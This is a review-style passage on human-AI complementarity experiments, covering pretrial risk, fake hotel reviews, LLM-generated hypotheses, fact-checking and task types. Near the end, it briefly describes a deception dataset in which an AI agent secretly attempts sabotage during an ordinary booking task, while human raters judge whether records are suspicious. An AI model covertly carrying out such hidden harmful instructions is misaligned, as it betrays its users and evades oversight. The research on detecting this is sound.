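### Predicting risk and the problem of bias

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied how laypeople used AI advice on pretrial risk and lending. According to Lai and colleagues' summary of one of these studies, participants who saw a risk assessment tool's predictions still predicted less accurately than the tool alone, and they behaved in ways that could worsen bias against minority groups.

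Such bias can arise even if the AI treats everyone equally. Suppose that an AI warns a participant about 30 Black and 30 white defendants whom the participant had considered safe, and that its warnings are equally accurate for both groups. If the participant accepts 20 of the warnings about Black defendants but only 10 of those about white defendants, twice as many Black defendants as white defendants will be reclassified as dangerous. An audit of the AI's predictions would not reveal this bias, because it arises from how the participant responds to them.

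*Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) lists three principles from Green's work on decisions of this kind. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it. They should correctly judge the algorithm's accuracy and their own, and rely on it accordingly. They should use it without bias related to race, gender or other sensitive attributes.

None of these principles requires the person to beat the algorithm, so a team can satisfy all of them without complementary performance. The fake review experiments easily meet the requirement of greater accuracy, but they do poorly on appropriate reliance, because telling people that the algorithm was 50% accurate increased their trust in it. The experiments also could not test for racial bias, so fake reviews are a limited substitute for decisions about defendants or borrowers, even though all of these are discovery tasks.

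### Rules written by language models

People shown highlighted words have to work out the reason for a pattern themselves, whereas large language models can describe patterns in plain sentences. *Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could use such machine-written hypotheses to make better judgements.

Their method begins by giving a language model a few labelled examples and asking it for hypotheses that might explain the labels. The model then uses each hypothesis to predict the labels of further examples, and the method ranks the hypotheses by a score:

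score = accuracy so far + α × √(log t / n)

Here, t is the number of examples processed so far, n is the number on which the hypothesis has been tested, and α determines how much the score favours hypotheses that have been tested less. For instance, with α = 0.5 and t = 100, a hypothesis that was right on 70% of 80 examples scores 0.82, while one that was right on 60% of 10 examples scores 0.94. The method therefore keeps testing the second, whose lower accuracy may be due to chance. When the leading hypotheses fail on enough examples, the model writes new ones to account for the failures. In one version, it also revises them using summaries of published research.

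Hypotheses based on data helped language models recognise stories written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, more than hypotheses based on research papers alone. The models' accuracy was 69% to 78% with the data-based hypotheses and close to chance, at 50% to 54%, with those based only on papers. One would expect this in a discovery task where experts have not yet described the useful patterns.

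The researchers then recruited 60 online participants and gave some of them three hypotheses. One hypothesis about the stories was that people write more conversationally than AI and use more idioms. Each participant judged 14 texts.

| Task | Without hypotheses | With hypotheses | Assistance gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 57.1% | 64.6% | 7.4 points |
| Stories written by AI | 58.9% | 73.1% | 14.2 points |

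Both gains were statistically significant, though the one for hotel reviews only narrowly (p = 0.04). Participants used at least one hypothesis for more than 90% of the texts. They saw no predictions or highlights, so they could not have improved by copying the AI's answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence than most that an AI can expand people's task intuition. An assistance gain of 7 points may be more useful here than a larger gain from displaying predictions, because people can still apply a rule when no AI is available.

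The evidence is still limited. Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, with few participants and with hypotheses they selected partly by their own judgement. Even with help, people detected fake reviews far less accurately than the linear classifier from 2020. Rules for spotting AI-written stories may go out of date quickly, because later models may write more conversationally, either by default or when asked.

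In a study with 220 participants, Qu and colleagues also found that, without AI help, people who had received explanations of the telling words detected fake reviews significantly better than people who had seen only the words. An explanation such as "fake reviews often use prominent place or brand names" thus seems to help people more than the word "Chicago" alone.

However, rules that sound sensible can be worse than no rules. When Qu and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to classify the Chicago reviews without rules, it was right 66.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 69.6% with rules it had written to explain the classifier's predictive words, and 59.9% with rules it had written from general knowledge alone. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a newer system that addresses this risk by running formal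 statistical tests on its hypotheses instead of relying on how well they predict.

People need this kind of protection because they tend to judge rules by whether they already agree with them. Qu and colleagues interviewed eight participants who had seen fake and genuine reviews with a classifier's predictions. The participants first saw highlighted words with the predictions, and then explanations as well. Seven accepted the explanations that matched their own ideas about fake reviews and rejected others. The researchers regard this as well-calibrated trust, but people do little better than chance at this task without help, so their existing ideas are a weak test of whether an explanation is true.

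### Small stakes and shared information

Most of these experiments randomly assigned participants to groups, so the differences between groups are good evidence of assistance gains for those participants. How far the gains apply to other decision makers depends on their motivation and knowledge of the case.

The participants had little financial reason to try hard. In Lai and Tan's experiment, a correct answer earned an extra two cents, so someone who improved from 10 correct answers to 14 gained eight cents. In the 2020 experiments, the same improvement was worth 20 cents. Payments in experiments on criminal justice are not much larger. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants assessed the risk of 50 defendants and earned an average bonus of $2.31.

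Low effort could exaggerate the assistance gain. Ott and colleagues originally wanted Mechanical Turk workers to judge their reviews but gave up because some seemed to answer at random. Workers who do this score about 50% alone and can improve a great deal by copying a prediction without reading the review. Lai and colleagues suspected that AI assistance merely corrects inattention in emulation tasks, and the same suspicion applies to these discovery tasks. Inattention probably doesn't explain most of the gain, since the student volunteers, who had no payment to maximise, did only slightly better than chance. Higher stakes could also change how people respond to advice. A judge who is accountable for a decision might check a prediction more carefully or be more reluctant to depart from it.

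The participants, like the AI, also had only the text of each review. A review site can examine an account's history, and a hotel can look for a matching booking. As the experiment on house prices showed, having facts that the AI lacks is one of the main ways people can improve on its predictions. Experiments that remove this advantage are likely to find no complementary performance, however the AI's assistance is displayed. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a hotel manager with a guest list would do.

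Lai and colleagues also drew the test reviews from the same Chicago dataset as the training reviews, so the patterns the AI had learned still held and it made few errors for people to correct. People might contribute more in out-of-distribution cases, such as reviews from another city, which is why Liu, Lai and Tan included unfamiliar kinds of defendants in their later experiment on pretrial release.

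## Experiments on tasks where people define the answer

People are poor at detecting fake reviews, so AI assistance could help them a lot. It seems unable to help with emulation tasks, because people define the correct answer and are therefore right by definition.

An individual reading a review can still skim and miss the last sentence, take too long, or interpret the review differently from most other readers. AI assistance might correct any of these faults, but people as a group would learn nothing new from it. Liu and colleagues regard such corrections as better data annotation and argue that they may differ in kind from better predictions about defendants.

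Theory also suggests that the gains should be small. Amin and colleagues show that even an ideal decision maker gains less from the same AI information the more they already know. Someone who already labels 98 of 100 documents correctly can improve by at most two percentage points with any assistant.

### Reviews and law-school questions

In many experiments, the AI was more accurate than the participants, so people could improve simply by always following it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this raises the question of why a person should be involved at all. Bansal and colleagues made the AI about as accurate as people, so that always following it would not be an easy way to improve.

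The researchers recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers for three tasks. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were favourable, some did the same for 50 Amazon book reviews, and some answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. The AI was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a small language model by today's standards. They chose reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time and LSAT questions on which it was right 65%.

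The experiment also left out ambiguous reviews, which brought the task closer to pure emulation than sentiment analysis usually is. Participants who judged reviews learned the correct answer after each one. They earned an extra 50 cents if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they could not achieve by copying the AI.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. The same assistance improved accuracy by 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on LSAT questions. In all three tasks, people with AI assistance were more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

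Other participants also saw explanations. For reviews, these were words or phrases highlighted by either the AI or one of the researchers. For LSAT questions, they were short written arguments. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over the confidence score alone. On beer reviews, for example, accuracy was 88% with the AI's highlights. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the benefits and harm roughly cancelled out.

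The errors themselves suggest why confidence was enough. The AI misjudged 8 of the 50 beer reviews, and 7 of those 8 were among the 25 on which its confidence was lowest. Suppose that a participant followed the AI on the other 25 reviews, where it was right 24 times, and judged the uncertain ones alone with the usual accuracy of 82%. The expected score would be:

(24 + 0.82 × 25) / 50 = 89%

This matches what the teams achieved. The match doesn't prove that participants used this strategy, and they may have found the AI's uncertain reviews harder than average. But of the 90 participants who mentioned using the confidence scores, about a quarter described such a cut-off, mostly between 80% and 100%.

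Book reviews produced a much smaller gain, although the AI was just as accurate on them. Few book reviews were hard for people but easy for the AI, so it could rarely help. Participants seem to have noticed, since 30% of those whose comments the researchers analysed said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% for the LSAT.

Liu and colleagues count question answering as emulation, but the LSAT questions are closer to logic puzzles, whose answers people work out rather than decide. The test's writers set the official answer, but they cannot choose it freely, because a reader can argue from the text that an option is right or wrong. Participants also struggled with many questions that the AI answered correctly. If popular opinion defined the answer, most people could not be wrong about it. The largest gain in the experiment is therefore weak evidence about emulation tasks.

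### Why different errors help

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied how much the gain from combining a person's answers with an AI's depends on whether the two make different errors. They took 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each to four degrees. Five neural networks classified all 4,800 images, and 145 people classified 200 each and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The correct answer was the label of the original photograph, so people could be wrong about the distorted version.

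Participants never saw the networks' answers. A statistical model combined the participants' labels with the networks' afterwards, so the study measures how accurate the combined labels are, not how well people use AI assistance.

A small calculation shows why the combination can be more accurate than either source alone. Suppose a person and an AI each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. Each gets 48 right out of the 50 images they are confident about, and 32 right out of the 50 they are unsure about. For each image, we take the answer from whichever of the two is more confident, or the person's answer if they are equally confident.

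If both are unsure about the same 50 images, we always take the person's answer and still get 80 right. But if their confidence and errors are independent, the AI is confident about 25 of the 50 images that puzzle the person. We then get 48 right where the person is confident, 24 where only the AI is confident, and 16 where neither is:

48 + 24 + 16 = 88

The real data were between these extremes. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's confidence in the possible labels and a network's, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Adding a network's label to a person's could therefore improve accuracy more than adding a second person's, even when the network was less accurate than the person.

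This worked only if the person and the network were similarly accurate. AlexNet, an older network that performed poorly on these images, was sometimes less useful than a second person. On the most distorted images, person-network pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the model that combined their answers used both sources' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes, and 63.6% of the time when it did neither.

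Combining labels can also create false certainty. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), which uses the same image data, shows mathematically that a related method can produce miscalibrated probabilities when the person and the model base their predictions on the same features.

### Checking facts in AI answers

Developers use human ratings to train and evaluate AI systems, so errors in those ratings can affect the systems. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI could help people rate the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given users. The raters came from an online recruitment site and could search the web.

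The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to search the web, select quotations and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with this verdict.

Overall, the AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used the raters' votes for these 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest. This combination got about 30 more sentences right than the AI alone, raising overall accuracy to 89.3%.

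Those raters had seen no AI output, so the improvement came from dividing the work, not from AI assistance. To test assistance, Jain and colleagues ran ten further experiments, each with about 72 raters. On the uncertain sentences, unaided individuals were right 67.3% of the time. Those who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other display improved accuracy significantly.

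When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right 86% of the time if the verdict was correct, compared with 71% for unaided raters. But if the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, which is clear evidence that they relied too much on the AI. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because raters could read them and reach a different conclusion.

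In another round, the majority vote of raters who were given quotations was right on about 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Using these votes raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. The quotations may not fully explain the last two points of improvement, however, because the researchers opened this round to people who had taken part before. They also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the combined results may be slightly better than they would be on new sentences.

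Fact-checking lies between emulation and discovery. Whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C does not depend on what raters think, but this study used the majority verdict of three trained raters as the ground truth. Its instructions also counted an opinion as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held. A participant who disagreed with the raters because of decisive evidence they had missed would be marked wrong. Still, a fact-checker can usually look for the answer before deciding, unlike a judge predicting a defendant's behaviour.

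### Why the help faded with practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated the test with raters from the same pool, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Unaided individuals now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Dividing the work with the AI still helped, but the quotations no longer did. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when unaided raters handled the uncertain sentences and 90.5% when they had quotations. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, did significantly worse on the uncertain sentences than unaided raters (70.0% compared with 74.1%).

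One likely reason is that practised raters had become better at searching, so the quotations often repeated what the raters would have found themselves. The AI's verdicts were also still right only 60.5% of the time on the uncertain sentences, so raters lost more by deferring to them as their own judgments improved. Some of the change may be due to who took part, since the researchers did not follow a fixed group of people from one round to the next.

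The study also bears on Lai and colleagues' suspicion that assistance in emulation tasks merely corrects mistakes by inattentive crowdworkers. If inattention caused most of the errors, paying people to concentrate should have removed many of them. Jain and colleagues offered some unaided raters a bonus worth an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right. Their accuracy on the uncertain sentences was 68.9%, compared with 67.3% without the bonus, and the difference was not significant. Accuracy improved by about 6 points on the sentences the AI got wrong, so effort made some difference on harder cases.

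Raters also took longer over each sentence with every kind of assistance display, perhaps because they had more to read. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, some participants said that highlighted words helped them skim the reviews.

### Choosing which cases people should decide

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar result with a simpler kind of assistance. Their participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web. Some annotators had written the statements and others had labelled them. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

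The three economists calibrated these probabilities, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true. If the AI gives a statement probability x of being true, choosing the more likely answer is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing x. To maximise accuracy, the AI should decide alone whenever max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x), and people should decide the rest.

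In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements, and the researchers used these judgments to estimate V. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, it was no better than a coin toss, but people were correct about 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, people would have done better by following it. The best policy was to give people the statements with probabilities between 33% and 69% and let the AI decide the others.

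A second stage tested this policy with new participants. The table compares the results with those of Jain and colleagues, whose combined figures use majority votes.

| Who decides | Jain and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals alone | 75.1% | 68.9% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 73.3% |
| AI on confident cases, unaided people on the rest | 89.3% | 74.7% |
| AI on confident cases, assisted people on the rest | 91.3% | 74.9% |

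In both studies, dividing the cases between people and the AI was more accurate than leaving them all to the AI. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, assistance on the uncertain cases added almost nothing, probably because a probability near 50% gives people little information. Jain and colleagues' raters instead received quotations to read and judge for themselves.

When people saw the AI's probability for every statement they judged, they were right 72.3% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. The main problem was overconfidence in their own judgement. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1 points.

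These results come from 2024, and AI has improved since then. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements. With web access, it was right 86.4% of the time. They predict that the best division of work would still give people 13.9% of the statements but would raise accuracy to only 86.7%. This prediction assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

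Some of the remaining errors come from the labels rather than the AI. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the dataset and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. The sample is small, but it suggests a limit on measuring improvement against labels that people supply. Once an AI is about as reliable as the labels, a person who overrules it may be marked correct for making the same mistake as an annotator.

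### Recognising an error without knowing the answer

People can improve on an AI in these tasks because they are sometimes right where it is wrong. This is easiest when they can see the mistake at once. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, most people working alone correctly classified most of the book reviews that the AI got wrong. When the AI was wrong about a book review, highlighting the words behind its answer made people 5% more accurate than showing only its confidence. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, the same kind of explanation made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. This may be because an explanation helps people who already know the answer notice a mistake, but makes the mistake more convincing to people who do not.

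Fact-checkers often do not know the answer at first, but they can look for evidence. The fact-checking results fit the theory that assistance works best when people can verify an answer, since quotations helped inexperienced raters more than the AI's conclusions did. Yet even with quotations, individual raters in that experiment were wrong about more than a quarter of the uncertain sentences, so people who can look something up may still miss an error.

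The ability to spot errors in emulation tasks is unlikely to carry over to bail decisions, because a judge cannot immediately see that a prediction is wrong or look up the answer.

Dividing cases by the AI's confidence might carry over more easily, because nobody has to recognise a particular error. It requires evidence that people do better than the AI on the cases where its confidence is low. For bail, that evidence would have to come from recorded outcomes, which are incomplete because of selective labels. People would also need some knowledge or skill that the AI lacks, and a judge who has the same information as the AI may have neither.

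## Experiments that compare kinds of task

Results from separate experiments are hard to compare because the experiments usually differ in more than the task. Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews and Bansal and colleagues' experiment on beer reviews used different AI systems, displays and rewards, any of which could explain why people achieved complementary performance on the beer reviews but not on the hotel reviews. Changing only the task is a better way to test whether results carry over from one task to another. Several researchers have come close to doing this, but the differences between the tasks they compared only partly match the distinction between discovery and emulation.

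### Guessing professions and predicting reoffending

Liu and colleagues used the same procedure for three tasks. In the first, people predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. In the second, which used COMPAS records, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short biography from the internet and chose the person's profession from a list of five (psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor).

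Liu and colleagues regard all three as discovery tasks, presumably because a reader's opinion cannot change what someone does for a living. But guessing a profession is closer to emulation than predicting a crime is. A profession, like the star rating of a review, is a fact about someone else, but anyone who knows what surgeons and teachers do can usually infer it from the text. In pilot interviews, participants thought that the biographies contained enough information to identify a profession, but that the defendants' records lacked crucial facts.

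For each task, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on only part of the data so they could test it on out-of-distribution cases, which differ systematically from the training data. They trained the pretrial release classifier on defendants aged 25 or over, so younger defendants were out-of-distribution. The cutoff was 26 years for the COMPAS records and 281 characters for the biographies, with the shorter biographies left out of training. Each participant judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution cases. The table shows how accurate people and the AI were when each worked alone.

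| Task | People, cases like the training data | AI, cases like the training data | People, out-of-distribution | AI, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the defendants and 20% on the professions, so people's similar scores on the two tasks reflect much more skill at guessing professions.

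The researchers randomly assigned each task's 1,296 participants to six groups of 216. One group had no help, two saw the AI's predictions and explanations only during training, and three saw them both during training and with every case they judged. Seeing predictions with each biography made people significantly more accurate, but seeing them with each defendant's record made no significant difference. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if people gained more from assistance on tasks nearer the discovery end.

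The performance gap could explain this. On cases similar to the training data, the AI was 20.6 points ahead of people at guessing professions but only 7.5 points ahead at predicting violations of pretrial release. If assistance closed half of each gap, people would gain about 10 points in the first task and 4 in the second. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent suggests that two groups had to differ by about 4 points for the difference to be significant. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a 4-point gain in predicting violations.

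How far a team falls short of the AI depends heavily on how far people trailed it to begin with. On cases like the training data, teams did worse than the AI in all three tasks. They fell furthest behind in guessing professions, even though they understood that task best and might have been expected to catch more of the AI's errors. People started 20.6 points behind the AI on professions, so a team that closed half the gap would still be about 10 points behind. On pretrial release, a team that closed none of the gap would be only 7.5 points behind.

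The performance gap for short biographies (8.2 points) was close to the gap for defendants aged 25 or over (7.5 points), which allows a fairer comparison. Predictions improved people's accuracy on the short biographies in nearly all the comparisons between groups, but made no significant difference for the defendants. The performance gap is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though short biographies also differ from criminal records in many other ways.

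One such difference is whether people could tell right predictions from wrong ones. On biographies, people agreed with the AI's correct predictions much more often than with its wrong ones. The difference was close to 20 points, and 30 to 40 points for some groups on short biographies. On defendants like those in the training data, people agreed with wrong predictions about as often as with correct ones. Agreement of that kind is of little use. For example, someone who follows 75% of an AI's predictions, regardless of whether they are right, will score only 59% with an AI that is right 68.4% of the time:

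0.75 × 68.4 + 0.25 × 31.6 ≈ 59

This is slightly worse than the 60.9% that people achieved without help.

### Opposite patterns of agreement

With defendants, people agreed with the AI about 10 points less often on out-of-distribution cases than on cases like the training data. But with biographies, they agreed with it slightly more often on the out-of-distribution ones (by less than 4 points), even though the AI was less accurate on them.

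Liu and colleagues suggest that a short biography leaves people unsure of the answer, so they turn to the AI, and that a longer one makes them more confident, so they overrule more of its correct predictions. With young defendants, by contrast, people in the pretrial task mainly became less likely to agree with the AI's mistakes. To improve both kinds of decision, designers might therefore need to encourage people to accept correct predictions about professions and reject wrong ones about defendants.

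In the pretrial task, even participants who never saw a prediction agreed with the AI less often about young defendants. They could not have been reacting to the AI, so part of the pattern in the other groups could also come from participants' own judgements.

Teams came closer to the AI's score on out-of-distribution cases, at least partly because the AI scored lower on them. On young defendants in the pretrial task, several groups scored slightly higher than the AI, but never significantly, and the AI was right only 55% of the time.

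Interviews with 15 students suggest why people corrected so few of the AI's errors. The students tended to reject a prediction when its explanation contradicted their intuition. One disagreed with the AI because a "drug offense is not something serious". Another could not see why a charge of violence would make someone less likely to violate the terms of release. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may be more careful because a violation would have worse consequences for them. The explanation showed the pattern without giving a reason to believe it, as with the word "Chicago" in hotel reviews.

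The researchers also tested interactive explanations, which let people change a defendant's age or delete a word from a biography and see how the prediction changed. People were no more accurate with these than with ordinary explanations in any of the three tasks. People predicting defendants' behaviour found the help more useful when it was interactive, but people guessing professions did not. An experimenter who asked only how useful people found the help could have wrongly concluded that interactivity improves decisions in discovery tasks.

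### Removing task intuition

Biographies and criminal records differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much task intuition matters. Chen and colleagues isolated intuition by using one task and hiding what the inputs meant. Their 242 participants each saw eight profiles and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Every profile gave only an age and a level of education, along with a prediction and a highlight on the feature that had supposedly influenced the prediction most. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B".

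People who saw the real feature names agreed with the AI 54.32% of the time, compared with 70.64% for those who saw anonymous features. Both groups were judging income, so the source of the ground truth was the same. The difference came from whether participants could apply what they knew about education, age and pay.

The researchers invented the predictions and explanations, which let them separate two effects. Of the participants who saw the real names, 70 believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. The table shows how often these 70 agreed with each kind of output. Its example is a 25-year-old with a master's degree, but each figure also includes the opposite profile, someone in their late forties who had only finished middle school.

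| Prediction for the 25-year-old | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| More than $50,000 | Education | 90.71% |
| More than $50,000 | Age | 83.57% |
| Less than $50,000 | Age | 25.00% |
| Less than $50,000 | Education | 22.14% |

Participants mostly accepted predictions that matched what they would have guessed. Half of the predictions did, so someone who ignored the AI would have agreed with it 50% of the time. This suggests that people who knew what the features meant took little notice of the AI. The explanation had a smaller effect. The first two rows have the same predictions, so only the highlighted feature can explain the statistically significant 7-point difference between them.

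The experiment measured agreement with the AI rather than accuracy, because the profiles were invented and had no recorded incomes. Chen and colleagues describe the higher agreement in the anonymous group as over-reliance, but whether it would harm decisions depends on the AI. According to their theory, people with no intuition about a task do best by following every prediction, but the anonymous group rejected 29% of them. If an AI were right 68% of the time and people rejected 29% of its predictions at random, they would be right only about 57% of the time. People without intuition may therefore rely on a good AI too little, even though they rely on it more than other people.

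Predicting income is a discovery task with or without the feature names, so this experiment tests only the part of the distinction between discovery and emulation that concerns what people know. Lai and colleagues' two claims depend on people responding differently to AI when they know the answers less well, and in this experiment they did. But a judge rarely knows as little as someone looking at "feature A", so the difference between two real tasks would probably be smaller.

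### Easy and hard decisions

Task intuition can also vary between cases within a task. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, took the five-profession task from Liu and colleagues and compared easy biographies with hard ones. They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI to help them. If a is the share of people who chose the most popular profession, the difficulty is:

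d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

With five professions to choose from, *a* is at least 0.2, so *d* runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the answers are evenly spread. If 84% of people choose the same profession, *d* is 0.2, and if 60% do, it is 0.5.

The researchers selected 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified and for which the most common answer in a pilot study differed from the AI's. A participant who agreed with the AI on one of these had therefore probably followed it rather than made the same mistake independently. Each of the 200 participants in the main experiment saw five of these biographies with the AI's wrong prediction, along with 14 others that the AI had classified correctly. About half of the participants also saw highlighted words that explained each prediction.

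Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong predictions about easy biographies. The benefit shrank as difficulty increased, and for the hardest biographies people accepted wrong predictions slightly more often when they saw explanations. Zhang and colleagues had expected explanations to make no difference to easy decisions, since people hardly need help with them. But wrong predictions misled some people even about the easiest biographies, so explanations could still prevent errors.

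This is probably because people can use an explanation to spot a mistake only if they already know the answer. The paper's title gives this reason, and Bansal and colleagues' results also suggested it. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from just 14 biographies. The interaction between difficulty and explanations was significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118).

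This result does not necessarily contradict the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance only in the hardest mazes, because the two experiments made decisions hard in different ways. A large maze has a clear solution that takes a lot of effort to find, whereas an ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but no amount of effort will settle the answer. Many discovery tasks, including bail decisions, are hard in the same way as the ambiguous biography.

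Easy and hard biographies have the same source of ground truth, so comparing them does not directly compare discovery with emulation. A biography counts as easy in this experiment even if nearly everyone gives the same wrong answer, which can happen in a discovery task but not in an emulation task scored by majority vote. Still, most emulation tasks consist largely of cases on which people agree, so the result gives a reason to expect that highlighted words will do more to prevent overreliance when people sort documents than when they decide bail.

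Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wang and Yin gave people one task on a subject they knew a fair amount about and another on a subject they knew less about. Explanations that showed each feature's contribution helped people rely on the AI more appropriately only in the more familiar task. Zhang and colleagues point out that familiarity differs from difficulty, since a familiar subject can still include hard cases.

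### Diagnosis and prognosis

*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024) compared diagnostic tasks with prognostic ones, which are less certain because they concern something that has yet to happen rather than something that is already the case. According to *Data underlying the publication*, which accompanies the paper, participants looked for the best travel plan for a given scenario, considering factors such as budget, travel time and means of transport. The researchers varied how much information the task involved and how unpredictable its outcome was.

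The 258 participants relied more on the AI when the task was complex and uncertain, but they relied on it less appropriately. Complexity and uncertainty did not affect how much they trusted the AI. People may therefore rely more on an AI because they find a decision difficult, not because they trust it more.

The distinction between diagnostic and prognostic tasks differs from the one between discovery and emulation tasks. Detecting pneumonia is diagnostic and predicting reoffending is prognostic, yet both are discovery tasks. Deciding whether a document is about sport is also diagnostic, because the document already exists, but it is an emulation task. Prognostic tasks are nearly always discovery tasks, since people usually cannot settle by judgement what will happen later. The experiment is therefore most relevant to differences among discovery tasks. It suggests that people may use AI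 less well when they predict events than when they identify something that already exists.

### One AI across several domains

The studies by Liu, Chen and Zhang and their colleagues used simple or simulated AI systems and short inputs. Xu and colleagues tested a more capable model, GPT-5-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2025), on 1,886 questions from nine datasets. The questions covered knowledge and reasoning, factual search, long texts and deception. More than 420 people answered them without help from the researchers' AI, although they could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely only on them.

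The researchers then recruited 46 more people to answer the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. These participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The table groups the results into the four domains and omits one dataset of factual questions, which the researchers excluded because the AI answered 98.3% of them correctly.

| Domain | People alone, all questions | AI alone, all questions | People alone, uncertain questions | People with AI, uncertain questions | AI alone, uncertain questions |
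|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | 23.9% | 53.9% | 20.3% | 27.5% | 23.2% |
| Factual search | 58.5% | 86.7% | 31.7% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Long texts | 51.5% | 80.6% | 35.4% | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| Deception | 64.5% | 73.4% | 51.0% | 68.6% | 82.4% |

On the uncertain questions, people gained most where the AI was furthest ahead of them. They gained 19 points on long texts, where the AI led by 27, and 18 points on deception, where it led by 31. They gained only 7 points on knowledge and 5 on factual search, where they and the AI were about equally accurate. But those were the only two domains where people with assistance did better than the AI alone. As in the experiment on professions and defendants, the tasks that look most successful depend on whether people with assistance are compared with people without it or with the AI alone.

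People gained about as much on questions about long texts, which are close to emulation, as on detecting deception, which is closer to discovery. In the deception task, participants read conversations or records of an AI system's work and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. The correct answer depended largely on what the system had covertly done or persuaded someone to do. If the source of the ground truth mattered a great deal, one would expect people to gain more on deception. Similar gains are what one would expect if the performance gap mattered more. But the uncertain questions included only 16 about long texts and 17 about deception, so a few different answers could change the comparison.

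Some of the deception labels are also imperfect proxies. In one dataset, an AI agent carried out an ordinary task, such as booking travel, while under secret instructions to do something harmful. A record counted as deceptive if the agent completed both tasks and as innocent if it completed only the ordinary one. A participant who noticed a failed sabotage attempt could therefore be marked wrong for calling the record deceptive.

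Across all the domains, people used the AI's suggestions in much the same way as participants in earlier experiments. When the AI's preferred answer was right, assistance raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a significant improvement. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They were somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, but most of the benefit came from accepting correct answers rather than correcting mistakes.

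### Methods that failed to carry over

Fact-checking experiments had suggested that people and AI can do better together if people decide the cases on which the AI is unsure and the AI decides the rest. Xu and colleagues tried this on their full range of tasks. When they used the majority answer of several people for the questions assigned to people, accuracy rose from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a difference too small to confirm with their sample. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor indicator of which questions these were.

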